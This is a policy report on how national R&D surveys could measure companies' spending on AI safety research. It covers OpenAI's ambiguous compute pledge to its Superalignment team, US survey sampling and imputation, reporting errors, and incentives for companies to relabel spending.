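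Since money, staff and computing power are each inadequate measures alone, a survey should collect all three. It should also collect the same figures for the company's whole R&D, because the share that goes to safety research can't be calculated without those totals.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power to its new safety team, Superalignment, shows what can happen when a company leaves the unit undefined. The team was to study how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", using the industry term for computing power.

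*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source familiar with the team who said there was never a clear way to calculate the 20%. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

These readings would give the team very different amounts of computing power. If, to use invented figures, a company had secured 1 billion chip-hours a year, the team would get 200 million chip-hours in its first year under the first reading, 50 million under the second, and as few as 10 million under the third. Under the third, the company could give its team almost nothing for three years and still say that it intended to keep its promise.

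The base for the 20% was also easy to misread. "To date" fixed it at the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and described the promise as a fifth of the power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include future purchases.

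OpenAI reassessed the team's computing budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but about half a dozen people told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned this team down. Both heads of the team had resigned by the time OpenAI dissolved it and reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

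The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but the sources agreed with one another and with Leike that the team lacked computing power. They disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said it became worse after the board briefly fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start.

Still, Kahn's account shows only that the team received far less than 20%. That would be true if the team got 5% in its first year, but OpenAI would then have been on schedule under one reading of its promise.

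OpenAI could easily have made the promise measurable by committing a minimum number of chip-hours for each year, stating the type of chip, and specifying which projects counted. It could then have published what those projects used. The Manual's preference for asking performers applies here too, because the company's announcement recorded what it meant to provide, and only the team's usage records could show what the team received.

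### Which country counts the work

National R&D totals cover work done in one country, but the largest AI developers operate in several. The OECD counts research in the country where the unit responsible for it is based, regardless of who pays for it. Money from another company in the same group counts as external funding, as if it had come from a customer.

Research by Google DeepMind's London staff, for example, counts as British R&D, and money that Alphabet, its American parent, sends to pay for it counts as funding from abroad. In the American survey, NCSES asks companies based in the United States about both their domestic and foreign R&D, so Alphabet should report the London research as foreign R&D, which is excluded from the American total. Research by Google DeepMind's California staff counts toward the American total, not the British one.

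NCSES tells the American subsidiary of a foreign company to report only what the subsidiary owns, and to treat its owners as unrelated third parties. If a Japanese company paid its Californian subsidiary to do safety research, the work would count as American R&D, but the survey would collect nothing about the parent's own laboratories in Tokyo.

These rules let statisticians add countries' totals together without counting anything twice, as long as they use domestic figures. Adding a British total for safety research to a worldwide total from American companies would count Google DeepMind's London work twice. Under the same rules, a British survey alone can't show how much safety research Google DeepMind does, because it would cover only part of the organisation.

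If a London office sends a researcher to California for a few months and keeps paying her salary, her work can still count as British R&D, because the OECD gives more weight to which unit runs the project than to where people work. Someone who works remotely from another country for years normally counts as R&D performed abroad. The OECD doesn't specify how long someone must be abroad before the classification changes.

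Chips make this more complicated, because a team in London can run its experiments in an American data centre. If the London unit pays for the chip time, it is buying a service for its own research, and the cost is part of British R&D. Its parent might not charge it at all. A London team with $60 million of staff costs and $140 million of chip time would then report $60 million instead of $200 million. (These figures are invented.)

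When a public research institute uses a government building without paying rent, the OECD suggests estimating what the rent would have been, while making sure that the owner doesn't report the same cost. A survey could treat chip time shared within a multinational the same way, but the company's British and American offices would have to agree on the price and on which of them counts it.

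## How a national survey collects R&D figures from companies

National R&D statistics depend on companies applying the definitions and costing rules and reporting the results. In the United States, the Census Bureau collected these reports through the BERD Survey. The 2023 survey started with a list of 1,157,000 companies, and NCSES published the R&D total of $722 billion in September 2025.

### How the Census Bureau chooses companies

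The list comes from the Business Register, a Census Bureau database of more than 8.7 million workplaces with paid employees. The bureau compiles it from tax returns, an economic census and its other surveys. To make the list, the bureau groups the workplaces by company, then removes companies with fewer than 10 employees and those outside the survey's scope, such as farms, schools and non-profit organisations.

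Few of the remaining companies do R&D, so NCSES and the bureau divide them into two groups. About 32,000 have reported R&D before, and the bureau chose 21,000 of these for the 2023 sample. It had no record of R&D at the other 1,125,000 and chose only 25,000 of them, for a total sample of 46,000.

The bureau always includes companies with a record of large R&D spending and those with the largest payrolls. For most others, the chance of selection rises with size, which the bureau measures by past R&D spending if the company has reported R&D before and by payroll if it hasn't. The bureau takes the past spending figures from earlier surveys, financial databases or tax records.

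Most companies in the sample also represent similar companies outside it. If a company had a one in 20 chance of selection, the bureau multiplies its answers by 20. Companies that were certain to be in the sample represent only themselves. Relatively few companies do the vast majority of business R&D, so the random choice of the others adds little uncertainty. The standard error of the 2023 total, which measures this uncertainty, was 0.27%, or about $2 billion.

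### How a company answers

The bureau sends each company a letter explaining that the law requires it to respond and keeps its answers confidential. Companies now answer only online. For the 2024 round, the letters went out on 26 March 2025 and answers were due on 1 May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About BERD*.

One coordinator at each company is responsible for the whole form, but nobody at a large company is likely to know all the answers. NCSES therefore divides the questions into seven sections that the coordinator can send to different departments.

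| Section | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1. Company information | Ownership, lines of business, sales and employees |
| 2. R&D paid for by the company | Its cost and location |
| 3. R&D paid for by others | Its cost, and who paid |
| 4. Assets | Total assets and capital spending, including for R&D |
| 5. Management and strategy | The character and focus of the R&D, for research managers |
| 6. Human resources | The people who work on R&D |
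| 7. Tax | Claims for research tax credits |

A survey question about AI safety spending would need answers from at least two departments, because research managers know which projects have safety as a purpose and accountants know what those projects cost. If the managers gave only a percentage and the accountants only a total, they might have different projects in mind without noticing.

Companies with less than $1 million of R&D answer shorter versions of the detailed questions, and those with none skip almost the entire form. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Supporting Statement Part A*, its request for permission to run the survey from 2024 to 2026, estimates that about 80% of sampled companies have historically benefited from these shortcuts. It estimates that the survey takes 30 minutes for a company with no R&D and 18 hours for one with more than $1 million of both its own R&D and R&D that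 others pay for. Altogether, the survey takes companies about 124,450 hours a year and costs the government about $6 million.

The companies that do the most R&D get more personal attention. Under the U.S. Census Bureau and NCSES's *Survey Operations Plan for the Annual Business Survey (ABS) Reference Year 2025* (2026), which covers the first round after the two surveys merged, account managers contact about 500 companies before collection starts. Both agencies decided to keep the account managers because the managers had been very successful at getting the largest R&D performers to respond.

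### Checking the answers and filling the gaps

Several hundred automated checks run on the answers. About two-thirds look for arithmetic errors and contradictions, such as parts that don't add up to their total. The rest flag unusual figures for an analyst to review.

Both kinds of check would work on the draft safety question from earlier. The estimate for safety alone (line c) can't exceed the whole cost of the projects (line a), so a program could immediately reject any answer where it does. If line c had tripled in a year while the safety team stayed the same size, an analyst could ask why.

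Some companies reported little or no R&D when experts expected a lot. Some of these were contractors that recorded research for customers as a cost of sales. Analysts contacted the largest and asked for new answers. They can't do this for every doubtful figure, so errors remain in what companies report.

When a company leaves a question blank, the bureau fills it in by imputation. For a large company, an analyst may use its website, annual report or government records. For most others, a program makes the estimate. Suppose a company reports $50 million of R&D but doesn't say how much was for software. If software made up 40% of its R&D last year, the program could enter $20 million. If the company has no earlier answer, the program can use the share at similar companies. (These figures are invented.)

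If a company doesn't answer at all, the bureau usually gives more weight to similar companies that did. Suppose that the companies in one group have an expected R&D of $500 million, after adjusting for the sample, and those that responded account for $400 million of it. The bureau multiplies the respondents' answers by 500/400, or 1.25. A company with a one in 20 chance of selection that reports $3 million then adds 20 × 1.25 × $3 million, or $75 million, to the national total. (These figures are also invented.)

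This method works well if the companies that don't respond resemble those that do. With thousands of companies, many differences between the two groups should cancel out, though the method can't correct for a type of company that systematically avoids the survey.

### What the response rates mean

NCSES publishes several measures of response, and it would be easy to misread any of them on its own.

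| Measure | 2023 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unit response rate | 71% | Share of surveyed companies that gave a usable response |
| Coverage, known R&D performers | 94% | Share of the group's expected R&D at companies that responded |
| Coverage, other companies | 67% | Share of the group's payroll at companies that responded |
| Total quantity response rate | 70% | Share of the R&D total based on reported data, or on other data of equal quality |

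The law requires companies to respond, but 28% sent nothing and another 1% sent too little to use. A company counts as responding if it gives a positive figure for just one key item, such as its sales or number of employees, so some of the 71% counted as responding may have left the R&D questions blank.

Coverage is much higher among known R&D performers because it accounts for the size of each company's R&D. A missing answer from a company with $5 billion of R&D lowers coverage far more than one from a company with $5 million.

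The last measure is the most useful for judging the published total. By that measure, about $217 billion of the $722 billion came from imputation and extra weighting rather than from companies' answers. This is consistent with 94% coverage because a company can respond to the survey without answering every question about R&D. Much of the $217 billion probably still rests on companies' earlier answers.

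### How questions change

NCSES has more than 500 variables to collect, so it can't add questions freely. It asks about patents and technology transfer only in even-numbered years, when it leaves out the questions on application areas.

The agencies test important changes on people who will answer the questions. They planned up to 140 interviews with companies from the BERD Survey to test the merged form. A researcher would conduct 40 of these by video call, and respondents would complete the other 100 alone as an online test. The agencies wanted to learn what people thought each question meant, and whether answering other questions first affected their answers about R&D.

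A revised survey also needs approval from the White House budget office, after two rounds of public comment. For the merged survey, the first round began in September 2025 and lasted 60 days, and the second lasted 30 days, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). When the Census Bureau asked for comments on the BERD Survey in 2024, it received only one letter, from another government agency that uses the data.

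NCSES has also revised its questions based on experience. After a major redesign in 2008, it found reporting errors and rewrote the main question on R&D spending for 2009. The original question told companies what to exclude from their R&D. NCSES replaced these instructions with a series of specific questions, because companies' records don't always match the survey's concepts. For 2010, it deleted questions that companies had answered poorly in the first two rounds.

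This is a good reason to be wary of the draft safety question, with its long list of exclusions. It might work better to ask separately for costs that a developer already tracks, such as the costs of its safety teams, experiments and outside contracts, and let the statistical office calculate the total.

### How old the figures are

The 2023 results came out about 21 months after the end of that year, and the 2024 round had a similar timetable. The dates below are all planned dates except the mail-out, which is the actual date. The bureau had first planned the mail-out for February.

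| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| End of the year that the figures cover | December 2024 |
| Bureau mails the letters | March 2025 |
| Collection closes | Late December 2025 |
| Bureau reviews the totals and tables | January to March 2026 |
| Bureau delivers the tables to NCSES | March to June 2026 |
| NCSES publishes the results | 29 October 2026 |

Researchers can depend on old figures for even longer. In November 2026 the St. Louis Fed was still using 2023 data to show that businesses funded 88% of corporate R&D, up from just over 81% in 2011, according to EconoTimes' *US businesses fund larger share of corporate research spending* (2026).

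In AI, 21 months is a long time. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted from July 2023 to May 2024. If the 2023 survey had included a question on safety research, the team's first months of spending would have been counted in a total published 16 months after the team was disbanded. If the question were asked only every other year, the latest available figures just before each new release would describe a year that had ended almost four years earlier.

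The merger may not speed up publication. The Annual Business Survey has been slower than BERD, and its 2023 results were published on 17 August 2026, more than 31 months after the end of that year (NCSES, 2026). However, the plan for the merged survey gives companies nearly seven months to respond, compared with ten for BERD, which could save some time if the later stages take no longer.

NCSES partly makes up for the delay by asking companies what they expect to spend in the following year. It combined these projections with other data to estimate national R&D for 2024 at $993 billion. Using projections is reasonable for a national total, which rarely changes quickly. It would be much riskier for AI safety, because a developer's planned spending is little more than a promise, like the one OpenAI made to its Superalignment team.

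### How other countries do it

Other countries use much the same approach, though their laws differ.

| Place | Legal basis | Frequency | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Title 13 of the US Code requires companies to answer | Annual, with some questions in alternate years | Sample that includes all the largest performers |
| European Union | Regulation 2019/2152 requires member states to supply figures | Annual for the main figures, with more detail every two years | Each country chooses its own mix of surveys and administrative records |
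| United Kingdom | The Statistics of Trade Act 1947 requires companies to answer | Annual | Sample that includes the largest known performers |
| Canada | The Statistics Act requires companies to answer | Annual | Sample that includes the largest performers; companies also report planned spending |

Germany's figures are collected by Stifterverband, an association of companies and foundations, rather than by a statistical office. Stifterverband's *Ausgaben für Forschung und Entwicklung der Wirtschaft stagnieren* (2026) shows business R&D spending stagnating and the number of research staff falling.

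Some countries, including large economies, also publish much sooner than the United States, whose figures lag by nearly two years. EU member states send Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, preliminary figures within 10 months of the end of the year and final ones within 18. The UK's figure for business R&D in 2025 was available in 2026. China released its national total for 2025 in October 2026 (颜, 2026, *China's R&D spending up 8.2% in 2025*).

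In *Implementing the OECD Frascati Manual*, the OECD also proposes reference questions for business R&D surveys. The questions are consistent with the Manual and are meant as voluntary guidance for the experts who design official surveys. The OECD hopes that countries will test them widely before any revision of the Manual or new annexes to it.

A shared survey question on AI safety could develop in the same way. If a few countries tested the same wording on their own developers, they could find out whether it worked before anyone tried to add it to an international standard. Agreed wording would particularly help developers with offices in several countries, because they could answer every survey from one set of project records.

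### A survey of a dozen AI developers

Most of the American procedure exists because the Census Bureau has to learn about more than a million companies by asking a small fraction of them. If there were only a dozen AI developers to survey, a statistical office could ask them all, so there would be no sampling error. It could also assign an account manager to each one. Even if each developer spent 100 hours on its answers, their combined time would be less than 1% of what companies spend on the BERD Survey.

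The disadvantage is that one refusal could make the total almost useless. Suppose that the largest developer has $10 billion of R&D and refuses to answer. The other 11 together also have $10 billion, and they report $300 million of safety research. The American method would double their answers to make up for the missing company, giving an estimate of $600 million. If the largest developer actually spends 1% of its R&D on safety, the true total is $400 million. If it spends 6%, the true total is $900 million. (All of these figures are invented.)

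The method assumes that the missing company spends the same share on safety as its rivals, but differences between companies are a large part of what a safety survey would measure. A company that spends little on safety might also be more likely to refuse. The unit response rate in this example would be 92%, but coverage would be only 50%.

Imputation wouldn't solve the problem either. When a large company leaves out its total R&D, an analyst can often find a figure in its annual report, but developers don't have to publish a figure for safety research. The office could use the company's answer from the year before if it had one. That may be tolerable for a stable manufacturer, but an AI developer's spending can change too much in a year for the old answer to be reliable. It would be more honest to publish the total for the developers that responded, with a plausible range for the one that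 didn't, if confidentiality rules allowed it.

The office would also need a complete list of developers, and the Business Register can be slow to add new ones. To qualify for the 2023 survey, a company generally needed at least 10 employees on 12 March 2022. By this rule, the AI developer xAI, founded in March 2023, was too new for that year's survey. Mergers can also cause companies to drop off the list. While preparing the 2023 round, the bureau found that 100 large R&D performers from the previous sample were missing, mostly because their corporate structure had changed, and added them by hand.

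Even a developer on the register could look too small. If the bureau has no record of a company's R&D, it judges the company's size by payroll, which doesn't include computing costs. A hypothetical start-up with 20 employees might spend $300 million on R&D, nearly all of it on renting chips. Its chance of selection could be as low as one in 20. The survey would then probably miss it, but if the bureau did select it, the normal weighting would turn its $300 million into $6 billion. An analyst would presumably notice such a strange result, but it's much better to include the company from the start.

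The bureau already supplements its register with company filings and the membership lists of industry associations, such as those for aerospace and pharmaceuticals. An office could do the same for AI by looking at who has released advanced models, raised large sums or bought a lot of computing power. It should update the list shortly before each round and keep looking for new developers during collection.

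The office could also publish much sooner because it would have so few companies to follow up with. Developers would still need a few months to close their annual accounts, and analysts would need time to question them about the results, but the process might take six months rather than 21. The office could publish staff numbers and chip-hours more often, perhaps every quarter, because developers have to track both throughout the year anyway.

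## How accurate companies' own R&D figures are

Random sampling adds an uncertainty of only about $2 billion to the American R&D total of $722 billion. Companies' own mistakes probably add much more, but NCSES has no measure of them. It lists the usual causes as differences in how companies interpret the definition of R&D, keep their accounts and count part-time research staff. NCSES is particularly concerned about large defence contractors and companies that sell research services.

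Without a direct measure of accuracy, the best evidence comes from cases where companies changed their answers or someone compared those answers with another source.

### When American companies reread the definition

NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $892 Billion in 2022* called its early estimate of business R&D for 2023 "lower and more accurate" after some companies removed spending that did not meet the definition of R&D. NCSES decided not to revise the figures for 2022 and earlier, so they still include any such spending.

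NCSES describes the effect as meaningful but doesn't quantify it. Its growth figures give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Business R&D rose by between $36 billion and $44 billion in each of the four years to 2022, after adjusting for inflation, but the early estimate for 2023 was a rise of only $10 billion. If research had kept growing at the earlier pace, the companies' corrections would amount to roughly $30 billion, or about 5% of the total. Growth may also have slowed for other reasons, in which case the corrections were smaller.

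It would be easy to mistake such a correction for a slump. SSTI headlined its analysis of the 2023 results with the news that real growth in business R&D had come to a halt, and at least part of that halt came from the change in reporting. Suppose a company reported $10 billion of R&D in 2022, of which $1 billion was routine maintenance. In 2023 it leaves out the maintenance and reports $10 billion of genuine R&D. Its research has grown by 11%, but its reported R&D hasn't grown at all. (These figures are invented.)

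NCSES doesn't explain why the companies reexamined their R&D figures, but a tax change may have contributed. From 2022, American tax law made companies spread the cost of domestic research over five years instead of deducting it all at once, which gave many of them a new reason to classify less of their work as research. If that led them to reexamine their figures, the survey became more accurate because of a tax incentive, and a different incentive could make it less accurate.

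Companies are also poor at predicting their own R&D. In the 2023 survey, they expected to perform $815 billion of R&D in the United States in 2024, a rise of 13%, according to NCSES. SSTI reported a 2024 total of $765 billion, a rise of 6%. NCSES evidently didn't take the forecasts at face value, since it expected R&D in the whole economy to rise by only $56 billion.

### Britain's missing research

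Britain's official figure had the opposite problem. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the British survey, put business R&D at £25.9 billion for 2019, but companies claimed tax relief on roughly £47 billion of R&D in the 2019–20 tax year. Some difference was inevitable, partly because the relief covered some work done abroad, but such differences could hardly explain a gap of more than £20 billion.

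In 2022 the ONS concluded that its survey had represented small companies badly. The survey had relied heavily on businesses already known to do R&D and had missed much of the research at others. The ONS gave small companies more weight, which raised its estimate for 2020 from £26.9 billion to about £43 billion, and it later redesigned the sample.

Before the revision, British R&D was put at about 1.7% of gross domestic product, well short of the government's target of 2.4%. NCSES now gives a provisional figure of 2.90% for 2021, above the OECD average. Britain passed its target largely because statisticians counted existing research that the earlier figures had missed.

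The tax claims then proved unreliable too. HMRC, the tax authority, examined a random sample of claims for 2020–21 and estimated that error and fraud accounted for 16.7% of the cost of the reliefs, or £1.13 billion. In the scheme for small and medium-sized companies the rate was about 24%. HMRC's earlier estimates, which did not use a random sample, had been below 5%.

HMRC began to demand more information about each project, and the government made the small-company scheme less generous. In 2023–24 the number of claims fell by about a quarter, to roughly 47,000, but the R&D spending behind them barely changed, so most of the claims that disappeared must have been small. Some were probably bad, but others may have come from honest companies that no longer thought the relief was worth the paperwork.

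The ONS survey's estimate was too low because its sample missed some companies that do R&D, while the tax claims were too high because companies had a financial incentive to overclaim. A survey of AI developers should be less likely to miss companies, because there are few large developers and most are well known. A second source would still be useful, even an imperfect one, because the ONS might have taken much longer to find its mistake without the tax claims.

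### How much AI research American companies report

The US figures for AI R&D are a good test of how well companies can classify work by technology. For 2022, NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others* estimates that about 3,960 companies performed $37.0 billion of AI R&D, out of $691.5 billion for all R&D. NCSES notes that more than half of the AI figure is imputed or reweighted.

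Small companies do little of the research, so their missing answers would matter little. NCSES's *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector* found that companies with at least 250 employees performed 89% of the $29 billion of AI R&D in 2021. But in the 2022 table, the mark appears on the spending of every size group above 1,000 employees, and these groups account for $31 billion of the $37 billion total. About 40 companies with 25,000 or more employees account for almost half of the total.

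The survey always includes the largest R&D performers, and most of them respond, so the most likely explanation is that many large companies returned the form but left the AI question blank. They may have had no record of how much of their R&D involved AI. Biotechnology is the only one of the four technologies in the 2023 survey without such a mark, perhaps because companies usually do biotechnology in a recognisable laboratory, whereas machine learning can be part of almost any software project.

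AI R&D rose to $64.8 billion in 2023, of which companies paid for $62.4 billion themselves. NCSES again marks both the company-funded part and the rest as more than half estimated. The table compares the totals with the R&D expense that four large technology companies reported in their annual accounts. Apple's figures are for financial years ending in September, and Microsoft's are for years ending in June.

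| R&D, in billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 39.5 | 45.4 | 5.9 |
| Meta | 35.3 | 38.5 | 3.2 |
| Apple | 26.3 | 29.9 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 24.5 | 27.2 | 2.7 |
| The four companies together | 125.6 | 141.0 | 15.4 |
| AI R&D, all companies in the US survey | 37.0 | 64.8 | 27.8 |
| All R&D, all companies in the US survey | 691.5 | 721.8 | 30.2 |

The comparison is loose because the companies' accounts cover the whole world and include phones, headsets and office software, while the survey covers only work done in the United States. Still, it is a little surprising that total US AI R&D in 2022 was less than Alphabet's R&D alone. Much of what Alphabet and Meta sell depends on machine learning, which they use to rank search results and choose advertisements. Yet companies in the survey's industry group that includes web search portals reported $78.9 billion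 of R&D in 2022 and classed only 10% of it as AI.

The 75% increase in AI R&D in one year is even harder to interpret. It equals 92% of the growth in all business R&D. Some of it was surely real, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and companies rushed to respond. They may have moved engineers from other projects to AI, which would raise AI R&D without raising the total. But they may also have started to call existing work AI. According to EconoTimes, the St. Louis Fed found that the information industry devoted about 20% of its R&D to AI in 2023, compared with under 9% in the 2022 table.

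Imputation could have exaggerated the increase as well, because the Census Bureau may fill a blank with the share from a company's previous answer, which will be too low if AI is growing quickly. Suppose a company has $20 billion of R&D every year and said in 2021 that 5% of it was for AI. In 2022 the true share is 10%, but the company leaves the question blank and the bureau enters $1 billion instead of $2 billion. In 2023 the company answers 15%, or $3 billion. Its AI research appears to have tripled in a year when it grew by half. (These figures are invented.)

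The published figures can't separate these explanations. They are good evidence that AI research is growing. The St. Louis Fed estimates that it rose from about 3% of corporate R&D in 2019 to 9% in 2023, which is too large a change to dismiss. The figures are much weaker evidence of how fast it grew in any one year. The San Francisco Fed (2026) found that growth in public companies' R&D and capital spending had come entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI, so a few companies' guesses can greatly affect the total.

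AI safety research is a narrower category than AI R&D and harder to recognise. If large companies can't readily say how much of their R&D involves AI, most won't be able to say how much involves AI safety. Specialist AI developers should do better, because they have dedicated safety teams and far fewer kinds of work to sort through.

### Amazon's objection

Amazon told the US securities regulator that any line between R&D and its other technical work would be imprecise. It instead reports a broader item called technology and infrastructure, which was $85.6 billion in 2023. This includes research staff, but also the cost of maintaining its online stores and running data centres. Amazon would have spent nearly twice as much on R&D as Alphabet if all of this were R&D, but slightly less than Alphabet if half of it were.

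Software teams often mix research with maintenance, so Amazon has a point that the two are hard to separate, but even a rough split can be useful. Amazon's accounts also show federal tax credits for R&D, which a company can claim only by working out how much it spent on qualifying research, so Amazon evidently can separate the two when it has a strong enough reason to. The tax definition of research differs from the survey's, but both require similar records.

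Outsiders can also go wrong by treating a missing figure as zero. Koh and Reeb (2015), in *Missing R&D*, found that 10.5% of American companies that reported no R&D figure in their accounts had received patents, 14 times the rate among companies that reported zero R&D. Clearly, some companies that report no figure still do R&D. Similarly, a developer that left a question about safety research blank might do none, or might be unable to separate it from its other work.

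Because the line is imprecise, a survey could ask for a range. A hypothetical developer's estimate that it spent between $150 million and $300 million on safety research would be more informative than a guess of $225 million, because readers could see how uncertain the company was. A developer with good records could give a narrow range, and the office could ask the others why theirs were so wide.

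### Relabelling for a reward

Companies usually have little to gain from giving a wrong answer in a confidential survey, but Britain's tax claims show that R&D figures can be wrong when money depends on them. The best-known evidence of relabelling, in which companies reclassify ordinary costs as R&D, comes from China. Companies that spend enough on R&D there can qualify as high-tech enterprises and pay 15% corporate income tax instead of 25%. Under rules introduced in 2008, the minimum R&D spending was 6% of sales for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones. China lowered the minimum for small companies to 5% in 2016.

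A company just below its threshold has a very strong incentive to cross it. Take one with sales of 100 million yuan, profits of 10 million and R&D of 3.9 million. It needs another 100,000 yuan of R&D to reach 4%, and doing so would save it about 1 million yuan in tax, if it met the other conditions. (This company is invented.)

Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to study how companies responded to the tax cuts. Far more companies than expected by chance reported R&D just above their qualifying threshold, and unusually few reported R&D just below it. This alone doesn't show that anyone cheated, because a company could reach the threshold by hiring more engineers.

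Chen and colleagues looked for relabelling in companies' administrative expenses, which include R&D in Chinese accounts. If a company relabels the office manager's salary as research, its other administrative costs fall by the same amount, whereas there is no particular reason for them to fall when a company honestly increases its R&D. They found that other administrative costs dropped sharply, as a share of sales, at the thresholds. The drop occurred at a different point for each size of company, as expected from the tax rule, which makes other explanations less plausible.

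They then modelled how companies choose between real research and relabelling, and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D. The exact percentage depends on the model's assumptions, but the drop in other costs is visible in the tax records without the model. Most of the reported R&D was still real, and they estimated that doubling a company's R&D would raise its productivity by 9%.

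Tax incentives can lead companies to do more R&D, rather than mainly to relabel other spending as R&D. In *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), Dechezleprêtre, Einiö, Martin and colleagues studied a British reform that made somewhat larger companies eligible for generous relief. They compared companies just below the new size limit with those just above it. The eligible companies reported more R&D and obtained more patents, for up to seven years. Relabelling doesn't produce patents, so much of the extra R&D must have been real. This is compatible with HMRC's later finding of widespread error, because a relief can pay for real research at some companies and attract bad claims from others.

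Developers could be tempted to relabel other R&D as safety research if a government rewarded them for reporting more safety spending. In an invented example, a law exempts developers from some inspections if they spend at least 10% of their R&D budget on safety. A developer with $4 billion of R&D and $300 million of safety research would need another $100 million. It could hire several hundred researchers, or it could reclassify half of a $200 million preference training project as safety research. Reclassifying would cost nothing, and it would be hard to call dishonest because people disagree about whether preference training is safety research.

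Relabelling would also be harder to detect than in China. Chen and colleagues could see an unusual cluster of companies above each threshold because they had records for thousands of companies. Among a dozen developers, two or three just above 10% might be a coincidence. An office would have to examine each developer separately, for example by checking whether its spending on other research had fallen by as much as its reported safety spending had risen, or whether its safety teams had used more chips.

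Reputation might have a similar effect even without a law. In a published ranking, a developer would benefit from every extra dollar it called safety, not only the dollars that took it past a threshold. In a confidential survey, a developer gains little by exaggerating, because customers and journalists never see its answer. But a developer that had already announced a generous figure would probably be reluctant to give the government a smaller one, and its accountants might copy its press office's categories.

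Developers could also have an incentive to understate their safety spending. If a developer's lawyers feared records of research on a danger could later show the company had known about it, they might prefer a vaguer name for the project. A statistical office shouldn't assume that every error will make safety spending look larger.

### Questions that match companies' records

Better survey questions can prevent some honest mistakes. In 2009, targeted questions replaced NCSES's list of exclusions. According to NCSES, these questions lead companies to report an amount that fits the survey's definition of R&D, even if they started with a different idea of it.

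For example, the survey asked companies what they had paid partners for collaborative research and what they had paid for research services, then added the two. It no longer asked directly for the total R&D that others performed for them. The method was still in use in 2023, when companies reported $7.8 billion for domestic collaborative research and $37.5 billion for contract research. These add up to the published $45.3 billion for domestic R&D that companies paid others to perform.

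In the main question, companies start with their worldwide R&D expense and subtract adjustments. In 2023, they subtracted $65.8 billion from $897.5 billion, leaving $831.7 billion. Without the adjustments, the figure would have been 8% higher. The published table doesn't break the adjustments down, so some of the money subtracted may have been genuine R&D that belonged elsewhere on the form.

There is no good measure of how much the new questions improved accuracy. Business R&D fell from $290.7 billion in 2008 to $282.4 billion in 2009, but the country was in a deep recession, which could explain the whole fall. The 2023 corrections show that, 14 years later, some companies were still reporting spending that didn't qualify as R&D.

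An experiment could give a clearer answer. In 2010 the survey included two versions of its questions on innovation, one of them copied from a European survey. The wording made no statistically significant difference to the share of companies that reported innovations. A dozen developers are too few to divide into two groups, but each could answer two versions of a safety question a few weeks apart, and the office could ask about any large differences.

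### Checks, interviews and audits

Starting in 2014, the American survey's analysts examined companies that reported less than $10,000 of R&D and no R&D employees. They decided that many of these companies did no R&D and changed their answers to zero. This hardly affected total R&D spending, but it greatly reduced the estimated number of companies doing R&D, because each small company in the sample represented many others.

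Interviews can reveal why an answer is wrong. For example, a manager may have reported too many research staff by counting everyone in the research department, including people who spent most of their time on customer support. NCSES consults respondents by telephone and in person, and evaluates the survey afterwards. It suspects that clearer instructions caused an unexpected drop in the reported number of full-time equivalent scientists and engineers between 2007 and 2008. If so, the earlier figures had been too high for years without anyone noticing.

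Good records make these checks easier. An AI developer could write a short description of each project when it starts, giving its purpose, its main technical uncertainty and the expected share of the work that is about safety. Someone could then check a survey answer two years later without relying on anyone's memory. British R&D tax claims fell after HMRC demanded more detail, which suggests that paperwork can deter bad claims. But the relief also became less generous, so it is impossible to say how many bad claims the paperwork deterred.

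Random audits provide the strongest evidence because they also find errors that nobody suspected, as HMRC's did. A statistical office can use the same method without threatening penalties. It could select some of a developer's projects at random and ask two specialists to classify each one independently from its original documents. If the specialists agreed with each other but not with the company, the company probably misunderstood the question, whereas disagreement between the specialists would mean the definition needs work.

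Suppose a developer reports $400 million of safety research across 50 projects of equal cost. The specialists review 10 of them, worth $80 million, and find that $12 million doesn't qualify. If the other projects are similar, about 15% of the total, or $60 million, doesn't qualify. With only 10 projects reviewed, the true amount could easily be half or twice as large, but the office would at least know that the problem was worth pursuing and could review more projects the following year.

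When a company changes how it interprets the definition, the office should ask it to restate the previous year's figure under the new interpretation. Suppose a developer's reported spending on safety research fell from $300 million to $200 million because it stopped counting routine tests. If the restated figure for the previous year was $180 million, spending on the research it still counts grew by 11%. (These figures are also invented.) NCSES could hardly ask thousands of companies to do this every year, but an office with a dozen respondents could.

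## How totals are published without revealing one company's figures

On the form for the American R&D survey, the Census Bureau promises companies that it will use their answers only to produce statistics and won't publish anything that could identify them. This promise is easy to keep when thousands of companies contribute to a total. A survey of AI developers might include only five or ten companies, and one of them could sometimes work out a rival's spending on safety research from the total and its own answer.

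### The legal promise

Three American laws support the promise. Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the Census Bureau, forbids staff to use a company's answers for anything but statistics or to show them to outsiders. Title 26, the tax code, protects information from tax returns, which the bureau uses to build its list of companies. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), first passed in 2002, covers any federal agency that collects information for statistics under a pledge of confidentiality. Under Title 44, which now contains CIPSEA, an official who wilfully breaks the pledge faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

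The U.S. Code's ban on non-statistical uses covers any regulatory, law enforcement or other use of identifiable data that affects a particular respondent's rights or benefits. It also covers releases under freedom of information law. A safety regulator therefore couldn't use a developer's survey answers to fine the developer, and a journalist couldn't get them by filing a request.

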